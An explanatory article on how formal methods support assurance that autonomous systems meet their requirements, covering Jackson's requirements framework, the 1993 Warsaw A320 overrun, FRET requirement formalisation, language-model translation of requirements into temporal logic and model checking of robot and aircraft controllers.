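# Assurance of autonomous systems: how formal methods help show that requirements are met

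## Autonomous systems, requirements and what it means to assure them

An autonomous system is a machine or program that, for at least some tasks, makes decisions and acts on them without direct human control. Examples include driverless cars, drones that inspect mines and spacecraft that choose where to grip a piece of debris. A requirement is a statement of what should be true in the world while the system is in use, such as that the car hits nobody or that the drone gets home after losing its signal. Assurance is the work of giving other people good grounds to believe, usually before deployment, that the system will meet its requirements. Formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying systems and proving or checking their properties, provide some of those grounds, with the rest coming from testing, simulation, hazard analysis and engineering judgement.

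In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) use a scale of autonomy that runs from an operator who does everything to a system that never needs a human. In between are stages where a person must watch constantly and others where a person need only respond to a request. They distinguish this level of autonomy from its scope, meaning how much the system does by itself. For example, one robot vacuum cleaner only crosses a room and avoids the furniture, while another also plans its cleaning around the household's day. Widening the scope can lower the level of autonomy, because it may add tasks that the system cannot finish alone. Designers therefore often keep the scope narrow to get a high level of autonomy within it.

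### Why autonomy makes assurance harder

An ordinary car depends on its driver for much of its safety. The driver knows the traffic rules, notices when something looks odd, and will briefly cross onto the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash. Without a driver, the designers have to build all of these abilities into the system and then show that it has them. They may never have written some of them down. In *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023) give an example from Singapore, where one official driving handbook recommends a one-metre gap when passing a parked vehicle and another forbids crossing a solid double white line. A car behind a badly parked vehicle on a narrow road may have to break one rule or the other. Human drivers resolve this without much thought, but for an autonomous car somebody must decide beforehand which rule takes priority.

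Handing control back to a person is a less reliable fallback than it seems. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assured Autonomy*, the report of a series of three workshops, that the coordination between a system and its operator can itself introduce failures. They also stress that autonomous systems work in open environments. A fence can protect a factory robot from unexpected events, but not a system operating on a street, where conditions may change abruptly or people may want the system to fail.

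In an open environment, testers would have to try many more situations, and some faults appear in only a few of them. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a vehicle with a planner that drew its path, a safety system and a steering controller. The safety system braked hard if the vehicle strayed from the path and came too close to an obstacle. The steering controller limited how quickly the wheels could turn at low speed, to protect the steering gear. On a tight turn beside a concrete barrier, a vehicle pulling away slowly could not steer sharply enough to follow its path, so it drifted towards the barrier and the safety system braked. The lower speed tightened the steering limit further, and the vehicle could end up stuck and stuttering in the middle of an intersection. Each part did its job, and the fault came from an unlucky choice of the parameters that linked them.

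Learned components, usually neural networks, add a different difficulty because their behaviour comes from training on data, and a reviewer cannot inspect them to find the rule they follow. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues describe the choice between symbolic and learned decision-making as a compromise, since symbolic decision-making is often more transparent and easier to verify, while learned decision-making usually scales better. They consider the assurance of autonomous systems an unresolved problem and think that methods from conventional engineering will not be enough.

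An assessor may need to know why a system made a choice as well as what it did. Fisher and colleagues compare two cars that break the speed limit. One has the wrong figure for the limit, while the other has the right figure but speeds up because that appears to be the only way to avoid an accident. A log of speeds would show no difference between them, but they call for different responses. The first car needs a better map or sign reader, and the second raises the question of whether people want a car to speed in that situation. When Fisher and colleagues wrote, German law did not allow it, even to save a life. To tell the cases apart, the assessor needs to know what led to the decision, which is easier to find out from software with explicit goals and beliefs than from a neural network.

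### Requirements, specifications and assumptions about the world

A system can meet every line of its software specification and still fail the people who asked for it. In the 1990s, the software researchers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out how this happens. Zave traces the work from their first joint paper in 1992 to "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" in 1997, and sums up its message as saying that only the environment matters when it comes to requirements.

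Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, begins by separating the machine, which is the computer and software that engineers will build, from the environment, which is the part of the world where people will see its effects. The two meet only at shared phenomena, events and states that belong to both, such as a sensor reading or a command to a motor. A requirement, R, is a condition that the customer wants to hold in the environment. A specification, S, is a precise statement of how the machine must behave, and it may mention only shared phenomena. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, which Jackson wrote with Zave in 1995, adds that whatever the specification constrains must be under the machine's control. Assumptions about the world, W, fill the gap: they are the facts about the environment that hold whatever the machine does. The three belong together in one relation:

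W, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from what is to its left. (Jackson writes E for W.) If the world is as W describes it and the machine behaves as S prescribes, the requirement holds, and showing this should require no further knowledge of the environment.

Jackson's example is a lift. The passenger wants the car to come to the floor and stop there. But the car's position is not a shared phenomenon, because the software has access only to a motor switch and some floor sensors. Two facts about the equipment relate the switch and sensors to the car's position. The sensor at a floor switches on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below it, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. So the specification can be simple: set the motor to "up", start it, wait for the sensor, then stop it. The car comes to rest a quarter of an inch below the floor. If worn brakes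 let the car travel 12 inches instead of 8, the software still meets its specification, but the car stops 3.75 inches above the floor.

Some requirements are impossible for any software to meet. Suppose the customer also wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. This is easy to write in logic, but ordinary lift equipment cannot identify individual passengers, so the customer must change the equipment or give up the requirement. Designers of autonomous systems often face this problem, and they usually respond by adding sensors and a learned component to interpret the sensor data. That moves the difficulty into W. A floor sensor turns the position of a lift into a single bit, and an engineer can measure how well it does so. A neural network that turns camera images into "pedestrian ahead" plays the same role in the argument, but the link between its output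 and the presence of a pedestrian is far less certain.

Even the word "pedestrian" is ambiguous. Jackson insists that the basic terms of a requirement should name things that people can recognise reliably, and he shows how easily everyday words fail to do this. For example, it is unclear whether a cancelled flight is still a flight. Similarly, the designers of a car have to decide whether someone pushing a bicycle across the road, or sitting in a wheelchair, is a pedestrian.

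### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and ran off the end of the runway. Two of the 70 people on board died, a pilot and a passenger. An A320 is not fully autonomous, but its software made one decision that the crew could not override, and the accident has become a standard example of a false assumption. The official account is the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), which the University of Bielefeld transcribed (1996).

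The decision concerned braking. Ground spoilers (panels that rise from the wing to destroy its lift) and thrust reversers are dangerous in flight, so the logic locked them until the aircraft was on the ground. No sensor measures "on the ground" directly, so the designers used substitutes. The spoilers would extend only if the shock absorbers of both main landing legs were under load, at least 6,300 kg each, or if the wheels on both legs were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers needed load on both legs. The wheel brakes depended on wheel speed alone. The report's narrative gives that speed as 72 knots, but its description of the system gives 80 per cent of a reference speed that the aircraft computes.

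The crew expected windshear, a sudden change of wind, so they came in fast, and they banked right against the crosswind. The right landing gear touched down 770 metres past the start of the runway at about 151 knots, when the investigators would have expected about 130 for that weight. The pilot tried the wheel brakes at once, but they did not work. The left landing gear came down nine seconds later, 1,525 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The spoilers and reversers unlocked only then, and the wheel brakes took about four seconds more. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on. According to a commentary from the University of Bielefeld, the wheel signals did not help because the extra speed kept the wings lifting, so little weight rested on the wheels and the tyres slid over the water instead of spinning up.

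In Jackson's terms, R was roughly that the braking devices should work once the aircraft is down and the crew commands them. S was the locking logic, and the commission found the aircraft serviceable. W was the assumption that an aircraft in that situation has weight on both legs or fast-turning wheels on both. Even a valid proof of R from W and S would not have guaranteed R during those nine seconds, because W was false.

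Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, an essay on Jackson's work, gives a simpler version of the false assumption, that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving on the runway. He offers this only as a possible explanation, and the commission's account is more complicated. The load signal was accurate, because the left leg had not taken the load. The mistake was treating "both legs loaded" as equivalent to "this aircraft has landed and needs to stop". The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause, since they continued with a tailwind well above the 10-knot limit when they could still have gone around. It listed the design of the braking logic and thin guidance on landing distances as factors that affected the crew's actions. The accident therefore supports the limited but important claim that software can satisfy its specification at the very moment when the requirement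 fails.

Engineers can look for such assumptions before they lead to an accident. Van Lamsweerde recommends negating each doubtful assumption and asking what could make the negation true. He applies this to a car that releases its handbrake automatically when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the driver then wants to start. On a hot day, the air conditioning also speeds up the engine. Once somebody notices this, the designers can rule out that case or give the driver a button. The method depends on somebody thinking of each such case, and in an open environment there is no obvious limit to how many there are.

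### What a proof asserts

Formal verification checks a model, which is a mathematical description of the system and as much of its surroundings as the engineers think relevant, against a property, which is a precise statement about the model's behaviour. A safety property states that something bad never happens, such as a robot arm striking a person. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, such as a drone landing. Engineers need both, since a robot that never moves is safe but does nothing useful. A finite recording can show a breach of a safety property but not of a liveness property, because the good thing might still happen later.

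Jackson says engineers should be able to reduce any specification to statements of two forms. One requires the system to cause an event within a certain time whenever some condition is true, and the other forbids the event whenever the condition is true. He calls the first form liveness. Verification uses that term more strictly, and there the deadline makes the statement a safety property, because a violation can be detected once the time has run out.

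Three techniques recur throughout the field. Model checking automatically searches every reachable state of a model for a violation of a property. Theorem proving derives a property by logical steps that a computer checks. Runtime checking compares the system's behaviour with a property while the system operates.

Verifying that a model satisfies a property covers every behaviour the model allows, including combinations that no tester would think of. If the property does not hold, a model checker can usually produce a counterexample, a specific run that ends in the violation. However, as Wongpiromsarn and colleagues point out, the guarantee concerns the model and not the actual system, and "correct" means correct relative to the properties that someone wrote down. The model may not resemble the machine, a property may not capture the requirement, or someone may have forgotten a property.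 Farrell and colleagues report a case where the first of these problems mattered. A team formalised 20 requirements for a robot arm that grasps space debris and checked them with a combination of proof and runtime monitoring. Some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation ran up against the limits of the physical hardware on the test bench.

Engineers therefore distinguish verification, validation and certification. Verification means checking that a system, or a model of it, meets its specification. Validation means checking that the specification and the assumptions behind it are right, given what people need and how the world behaves. In the Warsaw case, the system could have passed verification completely, and finding the gap would have required validation. Fisher and colleagues define certification as an independent body's determination that a system complies with regulations,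 and they call it a legal assessment more than a scientific one. Certifiers rely on standards, in which experts set out how to show compliance, but most of the standards that Fisher and colleagues surveyed contained little guidance on autonomy or uncertainty.

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on safety-related electrical, electronic and software functions working correctly, including when faults occur. For example, an airbag controller must still fire the airbag after a sensor breaks. The general international standard is IEC 61508, which the car industry has adapted as ISO 26262. RVS, a research group at Bielefeld, notes that under IEC 61508 the safety requirements for software come from those of the whole system because, as Jackson would also argue, only the actions of the hardware that software controls can be safe or unsafe.

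An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has stated properties in a stated context. A safety case is an assurance case about safety. The argument may draw on proofs, test results, field data and expert judgement, and must show how together they support the main claim. Topcu and colleagues hold that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, which includes the environment, assumptions and expected faults, and that it should ideally adapt as these change. An argument for a delivery robot on a university campus in summer does not apply to the same robot on icy pavements.

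Several links therefore connect a requirement to a deployed system. Someone has to turn the requirement into a formal property and build a model, the model has to match the code and the hardware, the learned components have to behave well on inputs that nobody has collected, and the world has to keep resembling W. The central question for formal methods here is which of these links engineers can prove and which they can only support with evidence.

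## Turning a written requirement into a formal property

Most requirements start as sentences in ordinary English, but a model checker needs a formula. Engineers usually turn one into the other in five steps. They collect the requirements, often from an analysis of what could go wrong. They rewrite each one in a restricted form of English that allows only one reading, then translate it into temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and time. They check the whole set for conflicts, and finally ask the people who wrote the original sentences whether the formulas mean what they intended. Engineers often have to return to an earlier step when they find a problem at a later one.

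*Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) works through 146 requirements for a robot that helps people get dressed. The requirements came from a hazard analysis, in which analysts listed the mistakes a user might make during dressing and asked what would happen if the robot left out an action, performed it when it should not, performed it too early or too late, or used a wrong value. For the hazard that the user obstructs the robot's path, the analysts recommended tracking the user's position, alerting the user at a defined boundary "and/or" providing an emergency stop. A tester could not tell from this wording which of these the robot must do.

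### Restricted English

Chakraborty and colleagues used the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), open-source software from NASA's Ames Research Center. Engineers type requirements into it in FRETISH, a restricted English that FRET can translate automatically. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, places it in the middle of the range between natural language and full logic. A FRETISH sentence has up to five fields around the word "shall". Here is how they divide up a requirement for a rover, "when obstacle_near the rover shall within 2 seconds satisfy stopped":

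| Field | What it fixes | In the rover's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The modes of operation in which the requirement applies | Left out, so it always applies |
| Condition | What triggers the requirement | when obstacle_near |
| Component | Which part of the system is responsible | the rover |
| Timing | When the response is due | within 2 seconds |
| Response | What must then be true | satisfy stopped |

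Only the component, the word "shall" and the response are compulsory. If the engineer leaves out the timing, FRET assumes "eventually", which sets no deadline. In *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025) added an optional probability field, so that an engineer can require a response "with probability > 0.99".

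FRET looks up the combination of scope, condition and timing and fills in a prepared formula, so the same sentence always produces the same formula. Mavridou and colleagues extended the tool from 160 combinations to 560. To test the new formulas, they generated more than 7,000 small random models and compared each formula's result with that of a separate program. They found that, for a requirement limited to one mode of operation, an early version of the translation imposed no constraint if the mode never ended. They say a reader could easily have missed this error.

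A restricted language cannot express every requirement. Mavridou and colleagues could write 334 of the 391 probabilistic requirements they had gathered from research papers, a public benchmark and an industrial partner. Many of the other 57 set a time window that starts later than the trigger, such as "between 0.5 and 2 time units". *FRETting about Requirements* (2021), a study of an aircraft engine controller, also notes that FRETISH cannot express "for every" or "there exists".

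### What the rover's requirement leaves open

The obvious reading of the rover's requirement is "always, if obstacle_near then stopped within 2 seconds". Linear temporal logic treats a run of the system as a sequence of moments, and in that notation the reading becomes:

`G (obstacle_near → F[0,2] stopped)`

G means "at every moment from now on", the arrow means "if … then", and F[0,2] means "at some moment between now and two time units from now". But this is not the formula that FRET produces. In FRETISH, "when" is a synonym of "upon", and it triggers the requirement only at the moment the condition becomes true. Chakraborty and colleagues print the formula for a requirement of the same form, and for the rover it would be:

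`G ((¬obstacle_near ∧ X obstacle_near) → X F[0,2] stopped) ∧ (obstacle_near → F[0,2] stopped)`

Here ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and X means "at the next moment". The part before the last ∧ covers each moment when obstacle_near switches from false to true. The rest covers a run that begins with an obstacle already near. To get the simpler formula, an engineer has to write "whenever" instead of "when".

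The choice of word matters if a boulder stays in front of the rover for ten seconds. With "when", the rover must stop at some moment in the first two seconds, but it may then drive on towards the boulder, because nothing triggers the requirement again. With "whenever", each moment near the boulder starts a new two-second deadline, so the rover has to keep stopping, but it could still creep forward for a second between stops. To hold it in place, the engineers need a further requirement, for example that a rover that has stopped near an obstacle shall remain stopped until the path is clear, and they have to define "clear".

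The formula also drops the unit of time. Two steps of the model correspond to two seconds in the world only if each step lasts one second. Chakraborty and colleagues similarly warn that "immediately" means "at the same moment" in the model, which does not show that a physical robot reacts without delay.

If the rover's camera is broken and obstacle_near never becomes true, the rover meets the requirement even if it hits boulders, because in logic an "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. Engineers call this vacuous satisfaction. They can check for it by trying to prove with a model checker that obstacle_near never becomes true. If the proof succeeds, the requirement does not restrict what the rover does in that model. This check finds triggers that cannot occur in the model, but it does not show whether a real detector misses real boulders, which depends on the assumptions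 about the world, Jackson's W.

Vacuity also influenced where Mavridou and colleagues put the probability in a FRETISH sentence. If it came first, it would apply to the whole sentence, including the runs in which nothing triggers the requirement. If a boulder appeared in one run out of 200 and the rover never stopped for it, the "if … then" statement would still be true in 99.5 per cent of runs, and the rover would pass a requirement with a threshold of 99 per cent. They therefore put the probability just before the timing, where it applies to the response after a trigger.

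### Faults in the dressing robot's requirements

The 146 requirements for the dressing robot became 117 distinct ones in FRETISH. Some of the originals combined several duties. The recommendation about a user in the robot's path, for instance, became separate requirements to pause and remind the user to keep still, to alert a user who leaves the robot's operating range, and to make an emergency stop when there is a risk of collision. Other requirements were duplicates. The duty to pause and remind the user was identical to one that came from a hazard at a different stage of dressing. Chakraborty and colleagues kept both records so they could trace each hazard to the requirement that deals with it.

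Vague wording was another common fault. One requirement called for corrective action "in a timely manner", which became 30 seconds, while "timely" in another became five ticks of the model's clock. A "high level of accuracy" in detecting collisions became a probability of at least 0.9. These numbers came from an expert who had run dressing experiments in the laboratory. The tool revealed that a number was missing but could not show which number was right. The expert spent about ten hours over ten weeks on such questions. The team did not count the ambiguities, so the study gives no rate of faults per requirement.

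Some faults appear only when engineers examine the requirements together. A set of requirements is consistent if at least one run satisfies all of them, but this is a weak test because a system does not control its inputs. Suppose the rover must also keep moving for five seconds after a recall signal. The two requirements are consistent because in some runs no obstacle appears during a recall. But if the signal and an obstacle arrive together, no rover can satisfy both. A set is realisable only if some implementation could satisfy every requirement whatever inputs arrive. FRET checks realisability by dividing the requirements into related groups and passing each group to the model checker Kind 2.

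For the dressing robot, the checker found a conflict between requirements for spoken commands. Under one requirement, the robot had to confirm an ambiguous or risky command immediately. Under two others, it had to use several modes of communication before confirming, one when the command was incomplete and the other when background noise was too loud. Given a risky command in a noisy room, the robot would have to confirm immediately and also use several modes of communication first. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a new wording and ran the check again, but they do not report the result.

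In four of the six categories of requirements, the checker also found groups that failed at the first moment of a run because nobody had specified the robot's starting state. The researchers left specifying it for future work. The analysis had gaps because Kind 2 ran out of time on several groups and crashed on one, and FRET ignores probabilities when it checks realisability. This was a single case study, and the researchers do not claim that other sets of requirements would show the same pattern.

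Formalisation can introduce faults as well as expose them. One requirement was that the robot listen for the user's speech while giving audio feedback, and another was that it stop the feedback when the user spoke. Both became the same FRETISH sentence, which covers stopping the feedback but not listening for speech. A reader would notice the omission only by going back to the original English.

### Checking the meaning with people

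Because of errors like this, the people who wrote the requirements have to check the result, and most of them do not read temporal logic. FRET therefore explains each formula in words and diagrams. It also has a simulator for clarifying subtle points of meaning, as *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) describes. An engineer could use it to try a run in which the rover stops briefly and then drives on towards the boulder.

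This step takes time, even though the translation is automatic. Mavridou and colleagues spent about 30 hours over several months discussing 21 requirements with engineers at the aerospace company RTX, who already knew formal logic. The engineers' feedback was mostly positive, but they said that a novice's intuition would not be enough to understand conditions and modes. The distinction between "when" and "whenever" is one example. The industrial partner in the engine controller study found the FRETISH requirements much clearer than the originals and thought the main benefit was having to work out what each original sentence meant.

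### Translation by language models

Since expert time is scarce, researchers have tried to get large language models to write the formulas. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six models 15 requirements from real specification documents, with two worked examples in the prompt. Each model tried each requirement five times, and the researchers judged all 450 formulas by hand. The share of correct first attempts ranged from 63 per cent for GPT 5-mini to 83 per cent for GPT 5.2. With five attempts, each model got at least one correct formula for 87 to 93 per cent of the requirements. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

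Success rates varied widely between requirements. All six models translated some sentences correctly every time, but only 17 per cent of attempts succeeded for a rule that allowed manual override of an automatic mode except under two special conditions. A typical wrong answer, from GPT 5-mini, amounted to "always, if automatic mode is selected and neither condition is active, then manual override is permitted at the next moment". This formula permits the override when neither condition is active but does not prohibit it when one is. In that case the "if" part is false, so the whole statement is true whether or not the system permits the override.

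A model checker given this formula would pass a system that allowed the override at the forbidden time. A formula that is too strict does less harm, because the model checker usually produces a counterexample, and an engineer who examines it may discover the mistake. A formula that is too weak makes the proof easier, and nobody has an obvious reason to look at it again. The engineers then have a valid proof of the wrong property, along with a fluent explanation from the language model.

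Automatic checks catch only some of these errors. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, trained a three-billion-parameter model on requirements from 13 fields, including aerospace and medical devices. Their system rejects formulas that no run could satisfy and formulas that every run satisfies. On the test set, 93.7 per cent of its outputs were well formed, but only 27.8 per cent were logically equivalent to the reference formula. Of the wrong outputs, 71.6 per cent passed all the checks, so more than half of all outputs passed but had the wrong meaning. The most common error in the sample they examined was applying an operator to the wrong part of the sentence. For instance, "if p holds until q, then r" has a different meaning from "p holds until the point where q implies r".

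Large general-purpose models did worse on this test. The best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 15.4 per cent with five examples in the prompt, but all these models date from 2024. The figures are not comparable with those of Newcomb and Ochoa, whose models could choose their own basic terms and whose human judges accepted any reasonable reading. Quansah and Bonnah fixed the terms in advance and required equivalence to a single reference, although an English sentence may have more than one correct formal version. Part of the gap therefore reflects how strictly each study defined a correct answer.

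Running a model several times and comparing the answers is not a reliable check either. In Newcomb and Ochoa's study, GPT 5.2 scored best on first attempts but was the least likely to repeat the same formula, partly because it expressed the same meaning in different ways. On the override rule, however, models repeatedly made the same kind of mistake.

Human correction helps considerably. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), the interactive tool nl2spec reached 86.11 per cent accuracy when users could resolve ambiguities and 44.4 per cent when they could not. The tool shows which phrase became which part of the formula, so users can correct one phrase without rewriting the whole. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) describes a different aid, which takes rival formulas for the same sentence and generates runs that satisfy one but not another. In one such run, the rover would stop after one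 second and drive on after three with the boulder still ahead. An engineer can decide whether that is acceptable without reading the formulas.

A restricted language can also serve as an intermediate step when a language model translates requirements. Mavridou and colleagues found in one of their projects that translating into FRETISH first gave more accurate formulas than translating directly into temporal logic. Quansah and Bonnah's system uses its own intermediate language, and removing it reduced the share of equivalent formulas from 27.8 to 16.7 per cent. Formulas produced by either approach still need review. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), which tested language models on requirements for dialysis machines, warns that a formalisation can pass its checks and still miss part of the intended meaning. It advises against using the results in safety-critical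 work without independent expert review.

### Requirements on perception

"The car shall detect pedestrians" is easy to write in FRETISH as "whenever pedestrian_present the car shall immediately satisfy pedestrian_detected". The difficulty is that the software cannot observe pedestrian_present directly, just as it cannot directly observe the position of Jackson's lift. Its only evidence comes from the detector that the requirement is about. Engineers also cannot easily define pedestrian_present in terms of the camera's pixels. If they had an exact definition, they might not need a neural network to find pedestrians, since, as Luckcuck notes, learned components suit tasks where people cannot easily describe in logic how to reach the decision.

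Engineers can instead specify a proxy, a property related to the requirement but one that they can define. For example, the rover's obstacle_near could mean that a laser scanner detects anything closer than three metres, but the rover would then stop for tall grass and might miss a ditch. For neural networks, a common proxy is that two images that look the same to a person should get the same label. Engineers can state this mathematically and sometimes prove that a network satisfies it, but a network that never reports a pedestrian could also satisfy it.

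Other requirements set a statistical target. RTX's requirements are for a perception system on aircraft that taxi, take off and land by themselves. The system combines conventional and learned sensors and selects a single estimate from them. One requirement is that in automatic take-off mode, whenever there is an incursion on the runway, the system shall detect it at the next moment with probability above 0.99. RTX's engineers checked such formulas against a probabilistic model of the system, which includes the true state of the runway. On a real runway, somebody has to establish the true state separately, for example by labelling recorded images.

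The probability in a requirement also has to be written carefully. One of the RTX requirements specifies detection with a probability "greater than 0.99%" in English, which is literally a threshold of less than one in a hundred, but the formula has 0.9999. The English is presumably a slip, but a reader with only one version could not know that. Even a correct number does not specify which situations it covers. A detector that finds 99 per cent of pedestrians in a collection of daytime images may do far worse at night. Checking more frames may not help much either, because a camera that misses a person in dark clothing in one frame is likely to miss that person in the next.

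Engineers can also restrict the conditions under which the requirement applies. Another RTX requirement is that the system's estimate shall be accurate whenever conditions are ideal. This is much more realistic than requiring accuracy in all weathers, but somebody has to define "ideal". If the definition is so narrow that the conditions never occur, the system satisfies the requirement vacuously, just as the rover with the broken camera does. The system also needs to recognise when conditions stop being ideal. RTX's design can include detectors that raise a flag when sensor data look unlike the training data. Those detectors can also be wrong, so they need their own requirements.

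## Proving properties of decision-making software

In model checking, engineers turn a requirement into a formula and check it against a description of every state the software can be in and every step it can take between states. A person can do this check by hand for a very small controller.

Suppose the rover's controller has three rules. If the rover is driving and sees no obstacle, it keeps driving. If it is driving and an obstacle is near, it stops. If it has stopped, it starts driving again at the next step, because the programmer assumed the obstacle would be gone by then. A state records whether the rover is driving and whether an obstacle is near, so there are four states. The rules determine what the rover does next, but an obstacle may appear or vanish at any moment, so each state has two possible successors.

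| State | Rover | Obstacle near? | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | driving | no | A, B |
| B | driving | yes | C, D |
| C | stopped | no | A, B |
| D | stopped | yes | A, B |

The property to check is `G (obstacle_near → X stopped)`, which means that whenever an obstacle is near, the rover is stopped at the next moment. The model checker starts in A and follows every possible step, keeping a list of the states it has reached. A and C have no obstacle, so the condition holds there whatever the rover does next. B has an obstacle, and the rover is stopped in both successors, C and D. D also has an obstacle, but the rover is driving in both successors. The checker therefore reports the counterexample A, B, D, B, in which the rover meets a boulder, stops, and then drives on with the boulder still in front of it. A test in which obstacles always moved away after one step would have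 covered only A, B, C and missed the fault.

The programmer can change the last rule so that a stopped rover drives on only when the obstacle has gone. D now leads to C or D, and the rover is stopped in both. The checker goes through the four states again and finds no violation and no new states to visit. This is a proof, because every run of the model, however long, consists of these states and steps.

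### State explosion and abstraction

Each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of possible states, so thirty variables give 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. A checker that examined a million states a second would need about 18 minutes to cover them all, but nearly 36 years if there were 50 variables. Engineers call this state explosion. Many tools can handle groups of similar states together, which postpones the problem but doesn't remove it. Variables such as distance and speed are harder still because they can take infinitely many values.

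The usual remedy is abstraction, which means leaving out detail that should not affect the property. The rover's model has a single variable, obstacle_near, in place of a distance in metres. But an abstract model may allow runs that the real system could never produce, so some counterexamples are false alarms. It may also leave out runs that the real system could produce, which is more dangerous because the proof does not cover them.

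In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Dennis describes a cruise control with four inputs: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking and whether the driver is accelerating. Checking the program with these inputs in any combination and order covered 4,906 states and took 32 minutes. Dennis's team then assumed that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe, which cut the check to 1,677 states and about eight minutes. To see what would happen if the assumption was wrong, they removed the code that overrode a driver who accelerated when it was unsafe. The faulty program failed the full check but passed the shorter one. They then ran it in a motorway simulation where the driver could accelerate at any time, and a monitor correctly reported that the driver had broken the assumption.

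A model written by hand may also differ from the code. RoboChart, a graphical modelling language for robots from the University of York, narrows this gap by having engineers draw the model first. Each RoboChart diagram consists of state machines with clocks and deadlines, and has an exact mathematical meaning. Tools automatically translate the diagram into input for a model checker and can also generate a simulation from it. They can translate some diagrams for probabilistic model checking, which computes the probability that a model with random transitions satisfies a property. The engineers still have to show that the robot's sensors and motors behave as the diagram assumes.

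### Checking what an agent chooses

Another way to avoid a hand-written model is to check the program itself. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their colleagues do this for rational agents, which are programs with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. A belief here is just a stored item of information, such as "there is an obstacle". The agent makes the high-level decisions. Separate components, which may include neural networks, handle vision, route planning and motor control. They convert sensor data into beliefs for the agent and carry out its commands.

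This separation makes the check feasible because the agent rarely needs exact sensor values. For example, its decision may depend on whether the battery has fallen below a threshold, but not on the exact voltage. The researchers write the agent in a language such as Gwendolen, which they designed for verification. Their model checker, AJPF, runs the program with every combination of incoming beliefs that its model of the environment allows.

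Dennis illustrates the method with an agent with two plans: stop if there is an obstacle, and follow a path if there is one. The property to check is that if the agent believes there is an obstacle, it will try to stop. There are only four cases to check, and the property can fail when the agent believes there is both an obstacle and a path. If the programmer gave the path plan priority, the agent follows the path towards the obstacle. According to Dennis, the errors that AJPF finds are typically of this kind, where several things happen at once and the program has the wrong priorities.

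The proof covers what the agent will choose given its beliefs. It does not show that those beliefs are true, so the agent can satisfy the property and still hit a boulder, like the rover with the broken camera. It also does not show that the agent will succeed when it tries to stop, because the brakes may fail.

One argument for this limited aim is that nobody can model the real world precisely enough to prove what every action will lead to. People also judge human drivers partly by whether they made a safe choice with the information they had. A proof about choices can rule out that a car chose an option that was dangerous according to its own information, so after an accident investigators can focus on the sensors or the model of the world. But the proof does not protect a pedestrian whom the car fails to detect. Its value therefore depends on how much of the total risk comes from bad decisions,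 which may be the smaller part for a road vehicle with learned perception.

Decision rules are easier to check than perception, even when they change often. Farrell and colleagues describe work on the Care-O-bot, a domestic robot whose high-level rules control its movement, speech and lights. Its users can create new behaviours from existing actions, so the researchers model-checked the decision-making and helped verify the behaviours users added.

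### An unmanned aircraft and the Rules of the Air

A human pilot has to know the Rules of the Air, and a regulator might reasonably expect the same of software that replaces the pilot. Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, checked a simple aircraft controller against three of the British rules:

- When two aircraft approach head-on and might collide, each must turn right.
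- Near an aerodrome, an aircraft must make all turns to the left unless told otherwise.
- An aircraft must not taxi without permission.

The full rules run to about 15,000 words. The researchers chose clear rules that did not depend on specific heights or distances. They also wanted rules that could conflict, as they do when another aircraft approaches head-on near an aerodrome. Their formula for left turns makes an exception for this case, so they had resolved the conflict before running the model checker.

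The first version of the controller was a simple model for the model checker SPIN. It left out the physical world, and a sensor unit raised collision alerts at arbitrary moments. The controller satisfied all three rules, and each check took milliseconds. The second version was a Gwendolen agent with 44 plans, for which each check took minutes or hours. To test the method, the researchers deliberately removed the priority of collision avoidance over navigation. The aircraft then began to turn right to avoid the other aircraft, but turned back left to follow its route. AJPF found this error when the researchers checked the head-on rule.

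Webster and colleagues then gave the agent more discretion. When an approaching aircraft started to bank to its left, the new agent also turned left, because turning right would have made a collision more likely. This breaks the rule as written. The researchers replaced the head-on property with three others, for an approaching aircraft that intends to turn right, one that intends to turn left, and one whose intention is unknown. The agent satisfied all three. The researchers see no real conflict with the rule, because pilots are expected to show airmanship, the judgement to depart from a rule when following it would be dangerous. But they had rewritten the requirement to match the new behaviour, so the proof is useful to a regulator only if the regulator agrees that the new version is what the rule means.

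Webster and colleagues describe their work as a small first step towards certification. They note that a hand-written model of an existing aircraft's software may be inaccurate, and that many rules depend on ideas that are hard to formalise, such as likelihood or another pilot's intention.

Fisher and colleagues divide autonomous systems into three layers. In an unmanned aircraft, these correspond roughly to the autopilot, the Rules of the Air and airmanship. Different techniques suit each layer.

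| Layer | What it does | Suitable techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Responds quickly to the environment, for example by holding a heading in gusty wind | Control theory, theorem proving about motion, simulation and physical tests |
| Rules | Applies rules that someone has written down precisely | Model checking |
| Principles | Decides what to do when rules conflict or do not fit the situation | Checking an agent's choices, once people have agreed on the principles and their priorities |

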